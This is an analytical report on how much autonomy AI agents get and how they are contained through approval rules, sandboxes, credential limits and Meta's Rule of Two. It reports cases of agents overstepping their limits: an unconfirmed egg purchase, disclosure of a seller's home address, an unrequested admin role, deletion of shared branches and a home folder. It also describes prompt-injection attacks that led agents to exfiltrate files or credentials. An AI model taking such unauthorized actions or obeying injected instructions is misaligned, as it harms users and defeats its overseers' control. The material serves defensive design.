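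*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026), which proposes a measure of how far AI systems direct themselves, objects that these levels describe how people choose to deploy a system rather than the system itself. This is an advantage for someone defending a deployment, because they have to defend that choice.

#### Separating capability from permission

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, give each system two ratings. The authors work at ExxonMobil, the oil company, and designed the framework for its internal reviews. Reviewers first rate what the system is able to do, from C1 to C5. The rating caps its allowed autonomy at the level with the same number:

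- **A1:** the agent does a single task when a person calls it.
- **A2:** it gives advice, and people carry out every action.
- **A3:** it carries out multi-step work under supervision.
- **A4:** it pursues a goal within limits that people set in advance, and nobody approves individual steps.
- **A5:** it runs operations under policies that people have authorized.

Reviewers then ask whether the risk is acceptable and choose a lower level if it isn't. If even A1 is too risky, the developers have to redesign the system.

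ExxonMobil keeps two deployed systems one level below their caps. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. Its component agents each rate C3, but together they can turn a request to "find and fix data gaps" into a plan, which makes the whole system C4. The company allows it only A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It rates C3 but may only advise (A2) because installing wrongly sized equipment down a well is hard to undo.

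In this framework, an agent moves up a level when the organization accepts responsibility for more of its behavior. The framework leaves the definition of acceptable risk to a company's existing questionnaires. A3 is broad enough to cover both an agent that seeks approval for every action and one that never asks but takes only reversible actions. Zheng and colleagues say the two deployments show that the framework manages risk effectively, but they report no error or incident rates, so the deployments show only that reviewers can apply it.

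The ExxonMobil framework caps an agent's autonomy according to its general capability rating, so a C1 pattern-recognition model can't rise above A1 even if its mistakes are rare and harmless. This cap is debatable. Feng, McDonald and Zhang point out that a fairly weak agent can work alone on simple, well-defined tasks. A cap makes sense for open-ended work, where a weak agent will meet situations it can't handle, but for a narrow task the error rate is a better guide than a general rating.

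#### One agent, four labels

Suppose the refund agent issues refunds of up to $200 by itself and a clerk approves anything larger. The table shows a reasonable way to classify this agent on each scale.

| Scale | Label | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Feng, McDonald and Zhang | 4, approver | Removing every form of clerk involvement except the off switch |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | A.3, intermediate | Letting it settle all requests within stated circumstances |
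| Morris and colleagues | 4, expert | Ending continuous oversight of an agent that knows when to ask |
| Zheng and colleagues | A3, eyes on | Replacing approval with limits set in advance, if the agent rates C4 |

### How far the driving analogy holds

In both driving and agent frameworks, a level can specify who must act when the machine reaches its limits, and it can only be understood together with its conditions. But a car's only task is driving, and from Level 2 of J3016 upward, the driver's duty is the same whether the car is steering or braking. An agent can read a file, delete a database and email a stranger within a minute, and its user may want to approve only two of those actions. An agent's level can therefore change from one action to the next in the same setting, whereas a car's usually changes when a feature turns on or off or the road changes.

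A car's setting is also easier to define than an agent's, because a carmaker can list the conditions in the car's operational design domain and test against them. An agent's setting includes any text it reads, and an administrator can expand it in moments by connecting another tool. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate a Waymo robotaxi as more autonomous than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but less general, and the taxi's lower generality makes "high autonomy in certain circumstances" easier to specify.

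The analogy works better for a narrow agent, such as a refund agent limited to small domestic orders. J3016 assigns levels to features rather than to whole vehicles. Developers of broader agents can similarly assign a level to each type of action and state when that level applies.

### Several levels in one coding session

A single autonomy label is inadequate for an agent like Codex. For example, a programmer could ask Codex to fix an online shop's checkout page with the sandbox on and approval requests going to a reviewer agent instead of the programmer, as OpenAI allows.

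OpenAI's documentation implies at least three arrangements for this session:

- Codex edits the project's files and runs its tests without review, because those actions stay inside the sandbox.
- If it needs to edit a file outside the permitted folders, the reviewer agent decides.
- If it wants to operate another application through Computer Use, a feature for controlling programs on screen, the programmer must approve.

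On Feng's scale, the programmer is close to an observer of the edits but can still interrupt them. For the other application, the programmer is an approver. The reviewer agent's decisions don't fit the scale neatly, because the approver is an agent rather than the user who made the request. If the programmer stops to discuss how the page should treat expired cards, they become a consultant during that discussion.

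Users can also change the level partway through a session. In Claude Code, pressing Shift+Tab switches between permission modes, including one that accepts file edits and one for planning. In every mode, Anthropic prevents the software from approving certain actions automatically.

*Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026), a software engineer's guide to working with coding agents, describes such switching as normal during a single task. The guide also separates how far one agent goes alone from how many agents run at once and who coordinates them. Feng's levels don't capture the number of agents or their coordination. Someone who approves actions for 40 agents counts as an approver, just like someone who does so for one, but has far less time for each decision.

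### Whether anyone should build fully autonomous agents

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Hugging Face argue against the highest level of autonomy because risks to people grow as they hand over control. They reviewed research and product descriptions and considered how autonomy affects 14 values, including safety, privacy and efficiency. They found that some benefits also grow with autonomy, but saw no clear benefit from the final step to full autonomy.

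Their scale ranks systems by how much the model controls the program. At the bottom, the model's output has no effect on what the software does next. At successively higher levels, the model chooses between paths, selects tools, and decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the top, it writes and runs new code. Below the top level, developers control which code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may find a way around such limits that they didn't foresee.

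Mitchell and colleagues also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and discovered the error. The case supports human checks where a mistake would be catastrophic and people have independent evidence to consult, but it is weaker support for checking a $60 refund. The wider analysis identifies ways autonomy can increase harm but doesn't measure how often it does.

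Much of the disagreement depends on what "fully autonomous" means. The refund agent, which chooses among fixed tools, is one step below the top of this scale whether or not a clerk approves its payments. A coding agent that writes and runs a script meets the description of the top step even if a programmer approves every command. But elsewhere the paper defines full autonomy more narrowly, as writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude an agent that a sandbox reliably confines.

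Under that narrower definition, one could still argue that full autonomy can be acceptable in a bounded setting. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* accepts that the risks of Level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but suggests that careful development may be justified in a simulation or sandbox that keeps the agent's actions from affecting the outside world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are stricter and consider full autonomy undesirable unless the agent's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are limited and it is robustly aligned, meaning that it reliably does what people intend. The argument is sound within these limits, but few commercial agents meet them. A refund agent, for example, has to act outside a sandbox to pay refunds.

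Another reply is that human involvement sometimes makes results worse. Feng, McDonald and Zhang suggest this could happen when the information is too complex for the user to understand. If the refund agent gets 20 of 2,000 decisions wrong, and a tired clerk corrects 12 of them but wrongly overrules 25 good ones, the number of errors rises from 20 to 33. They offer this effect as a possibility and cite no measured case, so a developer who relies on it should compare the agent's results with and without a reviewer on the same work. Even if the agent does better without one, that would justify removing only routine approval, not the off switch. Feng, McDonald and Zhang keep the off switch at Level 5, and it leaves people with some of the control that Mitchell and her co-authors want them to keep.

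### What a level can add to a justification

A level helps state who is responsible for what. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, describes research in which people were unsure of their role when using an agent, and some misunderstood when they needed to take over. A retailer could avoid this by stating that the clerk is responsible for refunds above $200 and that the manager who set the threshold is responsible for the rest. As autonomy rises, responsibility shifts toward people who, like that manager, set the agent's limits. Zheng and colleagues expect failures at A4 to come mostly from faulty goals and limits, because nobody supervises the individual steps.

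An agent's autonomy level doesn't show that it is safe to grant that autonomy, just as a car's driving automation level doesn't show that the car is safe. Feng, McDonald and Zhang recognize this in their proposal for certifying agents. Developers would provide evidence that an agent stays at or below a stated level, not that it is safe there. They also note that an agent that needs approval to complete a risky task may be about as dangerous as one that doesn't, if its user would approve with a click.

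*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) therefore uses Feng's levels as only one part of a risk rating. It also scores 12 properties, including reversibility and the scale of potential harm, and a top score on any of them makes the agent high-risk. The refund agent would be high-risk at all five levels if reviewers gave its irreversible emails the top score. The method is cautious but imprecise, since it also rates every Level 5 agent as high-risk, even one confined to a simulation.

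Osmani recommends choosing the level according to how well people can verify the work, rather than how dangerous the task sounds. A team rewriting payment software can justify more autonomy than a team automating documentation if the payment team has strong tests, separate reviewers and a clean way to restore the old version, while the documentation team has nothing reliable to check the text against.

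## Sorting actions by reversibility and stakes

Probably the most common argument for letting an agent act alone is that staff can cleanly restore the old version. If they can easily undo a mistake, they lose little by finding it afterward, and approving every action in advance takes more work than the occasional repair. The argument is sound for many actions, but people use "undo" to mean several different things.

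### What undoing an action involves

- **Restoring** puts a system back as it was. A programmer who dislikes an agent's edit can bring back the earlier version of the file and has lost only some time.
- **Compensating** leaves the first effect in place and adds a second to offset it. If the illustrative refund agent overpays a customer, the retailer can claw the money back, but the customer may have spent it already and will probably complain.
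- **Containing** is all that remains when nobody can recall the effect. A company that leaks a password can change it, which stops further use, but it can't retrieve data that someone has already copied. A sent email is similar, because a correction doesn't make the recipient forget the original.

A developer who calls an action reversible should say whether its effects can be undone or only compensated for. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) proposes a design for company software in which every autonomous act must be authorized, audited and reversible. If "reversible" means that the effects can be undone, an agent under this rule could never send an email. If compensation is enough, the rule excludes very little, since a company can apologize for almost any mistake. The proposal is conceptual and reports no measurements, so it doesn't show how either version would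 work.

Reversibility also differs from stakes. Nobody can unsend a meeting reminder, but a wrong one does little harm. An engineer may be able to restore a deleted customer database from a backup, but the business could lose a day's sales in the meantime.

### The undo window

Most ways of undoing an action are available only for a limited time. Backups expire, and payment providers stop accepting cancellations. An action is therefore reversible only if someone notices the mistake in time.

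In the illustrative refund case, the retailer recovers half of the wrong payments through a bookkeeping check. Suppose this is because the retailer can cancel a refund only within five days, but the bookkeeper checks every ten. If mistakes occur evenly over time and the bookkeeper spots them all, half will be recent enough to cancel at each check.

Checking every five days would catch all the wrong refunds in time to recover the money. The expected loss would fall from $600 a month to nothing, and the bookkeeper would review the same number of refunds in smaller batches. Having a clerk approve every refund would cost $2,000 a month and still leave a loss of $240. A real bookkeeper would miss some wrong refunds, but would still recover about twice as many on the shorter schedule.

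### How coding agents apply the argument

In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic sorts actions into three tiers. Tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, run freely. Edits inside the project folder also run freely, because the user can review them through version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files. An automatic reviewer checks everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project.

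The reviewer's default rules block some reversible actions as well as irreversible ones. They block mass deletion of cloud storage and sending internal data outside the company, which may be impossible to reverse. They also block turning off logging, which an administrator can turn back on in seconds. This still makes sense because without logs, people may not notice the next mistake until it is too late to undo. Other rules protect colleagues, for example by stopping the agent from changing shared jobs it didn't create.

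The same command can be reversible in one situation and irreversible in another. Git, a version-control program, can restore any version committed, or saved, to a project's history, but the command `git reset --hard` discards uncommitted changes. Anthropic therefore gives the reviewer the repository's current status before such a command runs. For a push, which copies code to another repository, the reviewer checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted, because a push that is routine for a team's private repository could leak code if it went to a public one.

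OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends rating each tool as low, medium or high risk. The rating depends on whether the tool can write or only read, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is involved. A high rating can trigger an automated check or send the decision to a person.

Rating whole tools is simple but crude, since one refund tool can pay out $5 or $5,000. It helps to set different rules for different amounts, recipients or destinations. A rating from one deployment may also be wrong for the next. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* points out that the same agent has different data access and different stakes on a corporate laptop than on a personal phone.

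The guide also recommends human oversight of sensitive, irreversible or high-stakes actions "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows", and gives canceling orders, large refunds and payments as examples. A more reliable agent makes fewer harmful payments, but those it does make are no easier to reverse. A developer who removes the approval step because they have become more confident in the agent's reliability therefore needs evidence about its error rates.

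### Approval rules for purchases and messages

Consumer agents generally ask before spending money. Meta's personal agent, Muse, can compare products while its app is closed, but according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026), the user must approve each purchase, even after connecting the shop and saving a payment method. OpenAI's always-on agents, called Dots, follow a similar rule when they pay through ChatGPT Wallet. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (2026), the user reviews the items, total and card, then approves the purchase with a check such as a fingerprint scan. Google's AI search can now read a user's Wallet, but GeekRadar notes that paying still takes a separate step.

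Rules for messages vary more:

- Muse treats reading email and sending it as separate permissions.
- Dots look for useful work in the background with read-only tools, and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) tells users that they define what a dot may do on its own. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, repeats OpenAI's example of a dot that noticed a forgotten invoice, prepared it and sent it after the user approved.
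- Work, an agent from the French company Mistral, has the strictest rule of the three. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* states that it asks before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an external system.

On reversibility alone, messages need stricter rules than purchases. Shops often accept returns, and ChatGPT Wallet preserves the card's usual protections for eligible disputes, such as a defective item. But a message can disclose information that nobody can take back. In September 2026, Muse negotiated the sale of a man's item on Facebook Marketplace, gave the buyer his home address and arranged a pickup without his realizing anyone was coming. Sood (2026) reported in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that Meta was investigating and that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions. If Muse had stayed within them, the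 user had authorized actions whose consequences he didn't foresee, and a separate prompt before sharing the address would have helped.

Purchases may get more attention because they are easy to recognize and have a price. Approval still doesn't catch every error. GeekRadar notes that a shopper can see the correct price and miss that the shoes are the wrong size.

OpenAI expects to relax its rule eventually. Users would set limits on spending, categories or time periods and let the agent buy within them. A $100 monthly limit would cap the direct loss at $100 a month, however many mistakes the agent made. Messages have no similar cap, because one email can disclose a customer's whole history.

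#### Making the rule binding

A rule that an agent must ask for confirmation is useful only if the agent follows it. In February 2025, Operator, an earlier OpenAI browser agent, spent $31 on a dozen eggs for a Washington Post columnist without his confirmation. According to the NZ Herald, OpenAI's rules required confirmation before any "significant" or irreversible action, including a purchase.

ChatGPT Wallet has a stronger barrier. The user must approve before the payment network issues a token that stands in for the card, so the agent never holds the card details. One of Muse's payment routes also uses a stand-in, a virtual card limited to the approved purchase. These barriers might not stop an agent from buying from a shop that already has the customer's card on file.

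Developers rule out some actions altogether. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse high-risk tasks such as bank transfers, according to AARP, an American organization for older people. In Claude Code's auto mode, the reviewer is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. To send them, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

### How many actions are irreversible

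The best-known figures come from Anthropic's February 2026 study, which sampled 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

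Privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from reading the underlying data, so they had Claude make these judgments for each call from its context, including the conversation so far. In manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found that nobody was involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats the 80% figure as an upper bound on direct human oversight. The figure may also miss some human review, because a customer's staff could check the agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

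The 0.8% figure may be weak support for a particular agent, because that agent's mix of calls may differ greatly from the sample's. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the sampled calls, and agents that make many small calls, such as repeated file edits, count heavily. If the illustrative refund agent looks up four records, issues one refund and sends one email for each request, one in six of its calls sends an email that nobody can recall.

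The percentages also don't show how many of the roughly 8,000 irreversible calls in the sample lacked a safeguard. If safeguards were equally common for reversible and irreversible calls, about 1,600 irreversible calls had none. The true number could be close to zero if developers protected irreversible calls first, or much higher if they protected them less often than other calls.

Claude also scored each call's risk from 1, where an error would have no consequences, to 10, where it could cause substantial harm. The averages show why reversibility can't be the only test. Sending meeting reminders can't be undone but averaged 1.7, while retrieving and displaying patients' medical records averaged 4.4 even though it doesn't change the records. A rule that lets an agent read anything wouldn't account for the risk of displaying medical records.

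### Anthropic's severity scale

For a later analysis of Claude Code, Anthropic had a model rate the severity of harm from 0 to 10 in sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Anthropic states what three points on the scale mean.

| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fully reversible and confined to the local workspace | Overwriting a scratch file |
| 7 | Serious damage to a production system, one in live use | Deleting rows from a production database |
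| 10 | Irreversible harm to the whole company | Leaking all of the company's source code |

The scale combines reversibility and stakes into a single score. Deleting database rows scores 7 even though a backup might restore them, which is reasonable because customers may need the data in the meantime. But the score alone doesn't show why an action received it, and the remedy depends on the reason. Better backups, for example, would reduce the damage from deleted rows but not from leaked code.

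The scores are also rankings rather than amounts, so a developer can't use them as the average loss in the expected-loss formula. If one leak scores 10 and 99 overwritten scratch files each score 0, the average is 0.1, which looks negligible. A developer would do better to count the incidents above a threshold or estimate the cost of each type in money. The examples describe harm to the company, so a retailer would need to add examples of harm to customers, such as the disclosure of a home address.

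A second scale recorded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Anthropic used it to separate harm the user requested from harm the agent caused on its own initiative.

### Where the reversibility argument fails

#### Agents misjudge what they are changing

An agent may take an irreversible action because it misunderstands the situation. For example, it may mistake a database that colleagues are using for a test database, or someone else's branch (a separate line of work on the code) for its own.

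Anthropic's internal incident log has several examples. When a user told an agent to "cancel my job", the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, although it could have belonged to someone else. Another user asked an agent to clean up old branches, possibly meaning only the copies on their own computer, and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server. In a third case, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs using hundreds of GPUs. The automatic reviewer stopped that attempt.

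Developers therefore shouldn't rely on an agent's judgment that an action is safe to undo. Software can often check the relevant facts directly, such as who owns a resource, whether anyone else is using it and when the last backup ran.

#### Reversible steps can have an irreversible result

Rating each call in isolation, as the February study did, can't show how actions combine. For example, a coding agent might copy a password into a project file, commit the file and push it to a public repository. The programmer could easily undo the first two steps. The push looks routine unless the reviewer knows what the file contains and where it is going. Anthropic's reviewer treats a chain of commands as one action and evaluates what a script will do when it runs, which helps with some sequences.

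Small mistakes also accumulate. The retailer could cancel one wrong $20 credit in a minute, but if a fault produced 2,000 of them, customers might spend many of the credits before anyone reacted.

#### Rare actions can cause most of the loss

Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, 0.8% of them irreversible, and makes a harmful mistake on one in 1,000 actions of each kind. Each reversible mistake costs $5 to repair, and each irreversible one costs $5,000. The expected loss is $496 from the reversible actions and $4,000 from the irreversible ones, so 0.8% of the actions account for 89% of the loss.

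The loss figures are invented, but the result doesn't depend on an extreme difference between them. At these shares, reversible and irreversible actions contribute equally to the expected loss when an irreversible mistake is 124 times as harmful as a reversible one. An embarrassing email could be more than 124 times as harmful as a misplaced comma. The same calculation supports selective approval, because a person who checks only the 800 irreversible actions covers most of the expected loss.

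#### Exceeding authority can be wrong even if nothing is lost

An agent can wrong someone without changing anything, like a houseguest who reads the host's diary and puts it back. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer's private messages without permission* makes this complaint about Meta's agent, though Meta disputes the account. In a clearer case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and it chose a role with full administrative control. Nobody had agreed to grant that role, even though an administrator could have revoked it.

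A developer could include these wrongs in the expected-loss formula by assigning a number to the loss of privacy and trust, but then the developer would be deciding how much the user's consent matters. It seems better to ask first whether the user authorized the action, and to consider reversibility only if they did.

It is hard to decide how much a request authorizes. By default, Anthropic's reviewer treats anything the agent chooses by itself as unauthorized, and it treats "can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction. Applying this default to every detail would bring back constant prompts, since nobody specifies each step of a task. Anthropic makes exceptions for routine steps, such as installing software packages that the project already lists. A workable rule is to let the agent choose its method but require permission before it uses someone else's resources, obtains new access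 or sends information to a new recipient.

### Sorting the refund agent's actions

The retailer in the illustrative example can now assign each action one of four rules:

- **Act:** the action runs and the software logs it.
- **Act and report:** the action runs and goes on a list that a named person reviews before the undo window closes.
- **Ask:** the action waits for a person's approval.
- **Never:** the agent has no means of taking the action, and staff handle such cases themselves.

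All the amounts and conditions below are invented.

| Action | Can staff undo it? | Stakes | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order the customer is asking about | Nothing to restore | Low, if the agent can open only that customer's orders | Act |
| Issue a store credit of up to $20 | Yes, until the customer spends it | Low | Act |
| Refund up to $200 to the original card | Yes, within five days | Moderate | Act and report |
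| Refund more than $200 to the original card | Yes, within five days | High | Ask |
| Send an email written by the agent | No | High, if it discloses personal data | Ask |
| Send a refund to a different card or account | Rarely | High, and attractive to thieves | Never |

The two rules for refunds to the original card reflect the cost of checking. Having a clerk approve the 1,900 smaller refunds, which average about $42, would cost $1,900 a month and prevent about $240 of losses, so a report to the bookkeeper makes more sense. Approving the 100 larger ones saves only $20 a month more than it costs, and that margin disappears if the bookkeeper starts checking every five days and catches every mistake. The retailer might still keep the approval step in case a fault produces many large refunds at once.

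Sorting the emails changes whether they are worth checking. Reading all 2,000 would cost $1,000 a month, as much as the expected loss from leaks. But suppose 1,800 of them only confirm an amount, and all the leaks come from the other 200, which answer unusual questions. Ordinary software can write the confirmations from a template, and a clerk can read the 200 emails the agent still writes for $100 a month. The check pays for itself if the clerk catches more than one leak in ten.

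Refunds to a different account get "never" rather than "ask" because a thief who has taken over a customer's account can write a convincing explanation, and a clerk who approves requests all day may accept it. Honest customers who have closed the card they paid with will have to wait for an employee to verify their identity.

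## Limiting the damage an agent can do

In the illustrative refund example, the agent has no means of sending money to a different account, so the retailer's "never" rule holds however often the agent tries. Developers can extend this reasoning to everything an agent does. If its environment limits the worst outcome to a loss they can accept, they can let it run unattended whatever its error rate.

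Security engineers use the term "blast radius" for the most damage an agent could do with its access. Most safeguards make harmful actions less likely, or make them more likely to be stopped or undone. Developers have to estimate these probabilities, and their estimates may be wrong. Capping the blast radius limits the total loss even if they are.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) advises developers to limit the agent's environment before working on the model's behavior, because training only makes harmful actions less likely. On a prompt-injection benchmark from the security startup Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, but 5–6% of the time when they had 100 attempts and could adapt. Keeping a password out of an agent's reach prevents the agent from leaking it, no matter how many attempts an attacker makes.

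The same limits protect against accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux explained a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, quotes him as saying that this happened most often when Codex had full access, with no sandbox or automatic review. The model tried to set up a temporary folder and deleted the user's home folder by mistake. A sandbox that allowed changes only inside the project would have protected everything else in the home folder.

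### File, network and credential limits

A sandbox can impose three kinds of limit:

- **File limits** determine which folders the agent can read and which it can change.
- **Network limits** determine which outside computers it can contact.
- **Credential limits** keep passwords and keys away from the agent, or give it substitutes that can do less.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that file and network limits depend on each other. An agent with unrestricted network access can send out any secret file it can read, while one with unrestricted file access may be able to tamper with the software that confines it and regain network access.

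Limiting an agent's credentials reduces what an attacker gains by taking it over. In the web version of Claude Code, the keys to a user's code repository never enter the sandbox. The agent holds a restricted substitute key, and a program outside the sandbox checks each request before attaching the real one. For example, it confirms that new code is going to the branch the user chose. An attacker who controlled the agent could still send bad code to that branch, but couldn't steal the real key and use it elsewhere.

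A limit caps the damage an agent can do only if software can't ignore it. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen describes an early OpenAI prototype that tried to block network access by changing settings that most programs follow, but any program that ignored them could still get online. OpenAI replaced these settings with firewall rules that apply to a special user account, even though setup then required administrator rights.

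The boundary also has to enclose all of the agent's tools. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands, but its file-editing tools and connections to other services run outside it. Anthropic therefore considers it insufficient for fully unattended work, which needs the whole program inside the boundary. Anthropic adds that an isolated agent can still leak data through any connection it is allowed to use and damage any folder it is allowed to change. Willison (2026) endorses similar advice from a security researcher, which includes keeping home folders and cloud credentials out of an unattended agent's reach.

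### Why Anthropic built three designs

Anthropic limits its agents differently in three products, mainly because the products' users differ in how well they can judge what an agent is about to do.

| Product | Design | What the agent's code can reach | Who can grant an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | Temporary container | A workspace on Anthropic's servers that lasts for one session | Nobody |
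| Claude Code | Sandbox on the user's computer | Most files for reading, the project folder for changes, and no network by default | The user, one request at a time |
| Claude Cowork | Virtual machine | Folders the user selected in advance | Nobody, in the original design |

The claude.ai container limits the damage the agent can do, but it also prevents the agent from working on files on the user's own computer.

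Anthropic first relied on permission prompts to protect the files Claude Code needs. This was workable because most Claude Code users are programmers, who can usually tell what a command will do. But within weeks, users were paying less attention to what they approved. Anthropic then added a sandbox where Claude Code works largely without asking, and permission prompts fell by 84%.

A user who once saw 100 approval prompts would now see 16, and could spend about six times as long on each without spending more time overall. Anthropic doesn't report whether users read the remaining prompts more carefully, and the figure measures interruptions rather than harm. The sandbox also doesn't limit the worst outcome if users can approve exceptions, because a tired user may approve a harmful command.

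Cowork is for general office work, and Anthropic doesn't expect its users to judge a command that searches for files and deletes them, so it chose a boundary that doesn't rely on their approval. Cowork uses a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. The virtual machine contains only the folders the user selects, and the user's credentials stay outside it. A folder can be read-only, fully editable or editable without deletion, though overwriting a document can do as much harm as deleting it.

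This isolation caused practical problems. Cowork was unusable if the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent out of the machine and left inside only the code that the agent runs. It also moved out the locally installed connectors, partly because some of them need other programs on the user's computer. Anthropic considers the security lost by moving the agent minimal, since the machine still confines the code. But a developer who relies on the virtual machine to limit damage now has to assess each connector separately. The machine also hides the agent's activity from a company's security software.

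Matching the design to the user's expertise is sensible, but expertise may soon not be enough to supervise an agent. Anthropic notes that as agents write more ambitious commands, even technical users will find it harder to notice when something goes wrong. A programmer who can't follow a command needs the same kind of boundary as Cowork's users.

### Codex's default limits

By default, Codex running on a user's computer can read files almost anywhere, but it can change files only in the current project and temporary folders, and it can't make network connections. It has to ask before going further. OpenAI also makes some project folders read-only, including those that hold the version history and Codex's own settings. This helps stop the agent from erasing the history a user would need to undo its mistakes, or from loosening its own restrictions. If a project has no version control, Codex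 recommends read-only mode.

OpenAI's cloud version runs in a container and is offline by default once the agent starts work. Any secrets needed for setup are removed before then.

These local limits closely resemble those of Claude Code's sandbox. Both products let the agent read files broadly because network access is off. If a user turns it on to download one software package, the agent could leak any secret it can read. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes newer profiles, still in beta, that set file and network rules together. With these, a user can block the agent from reading files that hold passwords and let it contact only named sites.

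*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes stricter controls for OpenAI's own staff. They can't switch off the sandbox, and the system's secure store holds Codex's login credentials. Codex can contact approved sites but not banned ones, and it needs approval for unfamiliar ones. Staff therefore get more network access than the public default, but they can't choose full access.

Wiesen considered Microsoft's disposable virtual machine, which would have isolated Codex more strongly on Windows, but rejected it because Codex has to work with a programmer's real files and tools, and because home editions of Windows don't include it. The default limits are a compromise between safety and convenience, so they may not be strict enough for an agent nobody is watching.

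### Meta's Rule of Two

A developer also has to decide which permissions are dangerous in combination. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a test based on three properties:

- **A:** the agent processes untrusted input, such as email from strangers.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent may have at most two of these in one session. If it needs all three, it must have supervision, either from a person who approves its actions or through "another reliable means of validation".

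The rule is meant to prevent the worst results of prompt injection, which typically require all three properties: an attacker has to get instructions to the agent, the agent has to have access to something valuable, and it has to be able to act on it. Meta considers a hard limit necessary because nobody can yet reliably detect these attacks. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) summarizes a study that supports this view. Researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defenses against prompt injection and related attacks. By adapting their attacks, they broke most of the defenses more than 90% of the time, although most were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

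#### The email assistant

Meta's main example is a hypothetical assistant that reads a user's inbox, summarizes new mail and sends replies. A spam email contains instructions to collect private messages and forward them to the attacker. The developer can prevent this attack by removing any one property.

| Property removed | How | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A: untrusted input | The assistant reads mail only from trusted senders | Help with everyone else's mail |
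| B: sensitive access | It runs in a test environment without the real inbox | Nearly all of its usefulness |
| C: outward action | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person approves each draft | Some speed |

Restricting what the assistant can send is the most practical choice for most people, since they can still get summaries of all their mail. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode similarly limits outgoing network requests from ChatGPT that could carry private data to an attacker, according to OpenAI's description, quoted by Willison (2026). It doesn't stop ChatGPT from reading malicious instructions, which could still make an answer wrong.

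An agent's configuration can also change during a session. Meta suggests that an agent could start by browsing the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

#### Whether two properties are safe

Willison likes the rule but objected that an agent that takes untrusted input and can change things can do harm even without access to private data. Meta's original diagram had labeled every pair of properties "safe".

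Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without B can change things, but not in "any systems that matter" to its user's security. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

The reply answers Willison's example but makes the rule harder to apply, because the developer must now decide which systems count as sensitive. An agent that posts to a company's public social media account may see no private data, yet a stranger who hijacked it could embarrass the company. The account should probably count as sensitive, but careful developers might disagree.

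The rule also doesn't cover harm without an attacker, and Meta lists agent mistakes among the rule's limitations. An agent that reads only trusted instructions would satisfy the rule but could still delete a home folder by accident.

The illustrative refund agent reads customers' messages, opens their orders and pays out money, so it has all three properties and needs supervision under the rule. For refunds of up to $200, the retailer could argue that ordinary software provides reliable validation by checking that the order exists, that the refund doesn't exceed the price paid and that the money goes back to the original card. These checks would stop a thief from redirecting the money, but they can't establish whether a parcel arrived broken. That may be acceptable for a small refund, because the rule is meant to prevent the most serious outcomes.

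### Where containment fell short

Anthropic reports two cases in which data left through routes that its products permitted.

Anthropic's Cowork agent has to contact the company's own servers to function, so its network limit permits them. An outside party showed that malicious instructions in a file could make the agent send a user's files to a stranger through those servers. The network limit correctly checked the destination, but the servers allowed more than Anthropic had intended. Anthropic has since narrowed what Cowork can do there.

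The other was a controlled internal exercise in February 2026. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that looked like routine work but included sending credentials outside the company. Claude complied in 24 of 25 trials. Its safeguards rely heavily on what the user wants, and here the harmful request came from the user. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file and network access would have helped, so the exercise supports stricter containment.

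A permission allows everything the agent can do with it, including uses the developer never considered. Permission to contact a website covers every service the site offers. The refund agent's permission to email customers also lets it disclose anything it can read. Developers should therefore ask what someone hostile could do with each permission, as well as why the agent needs it.

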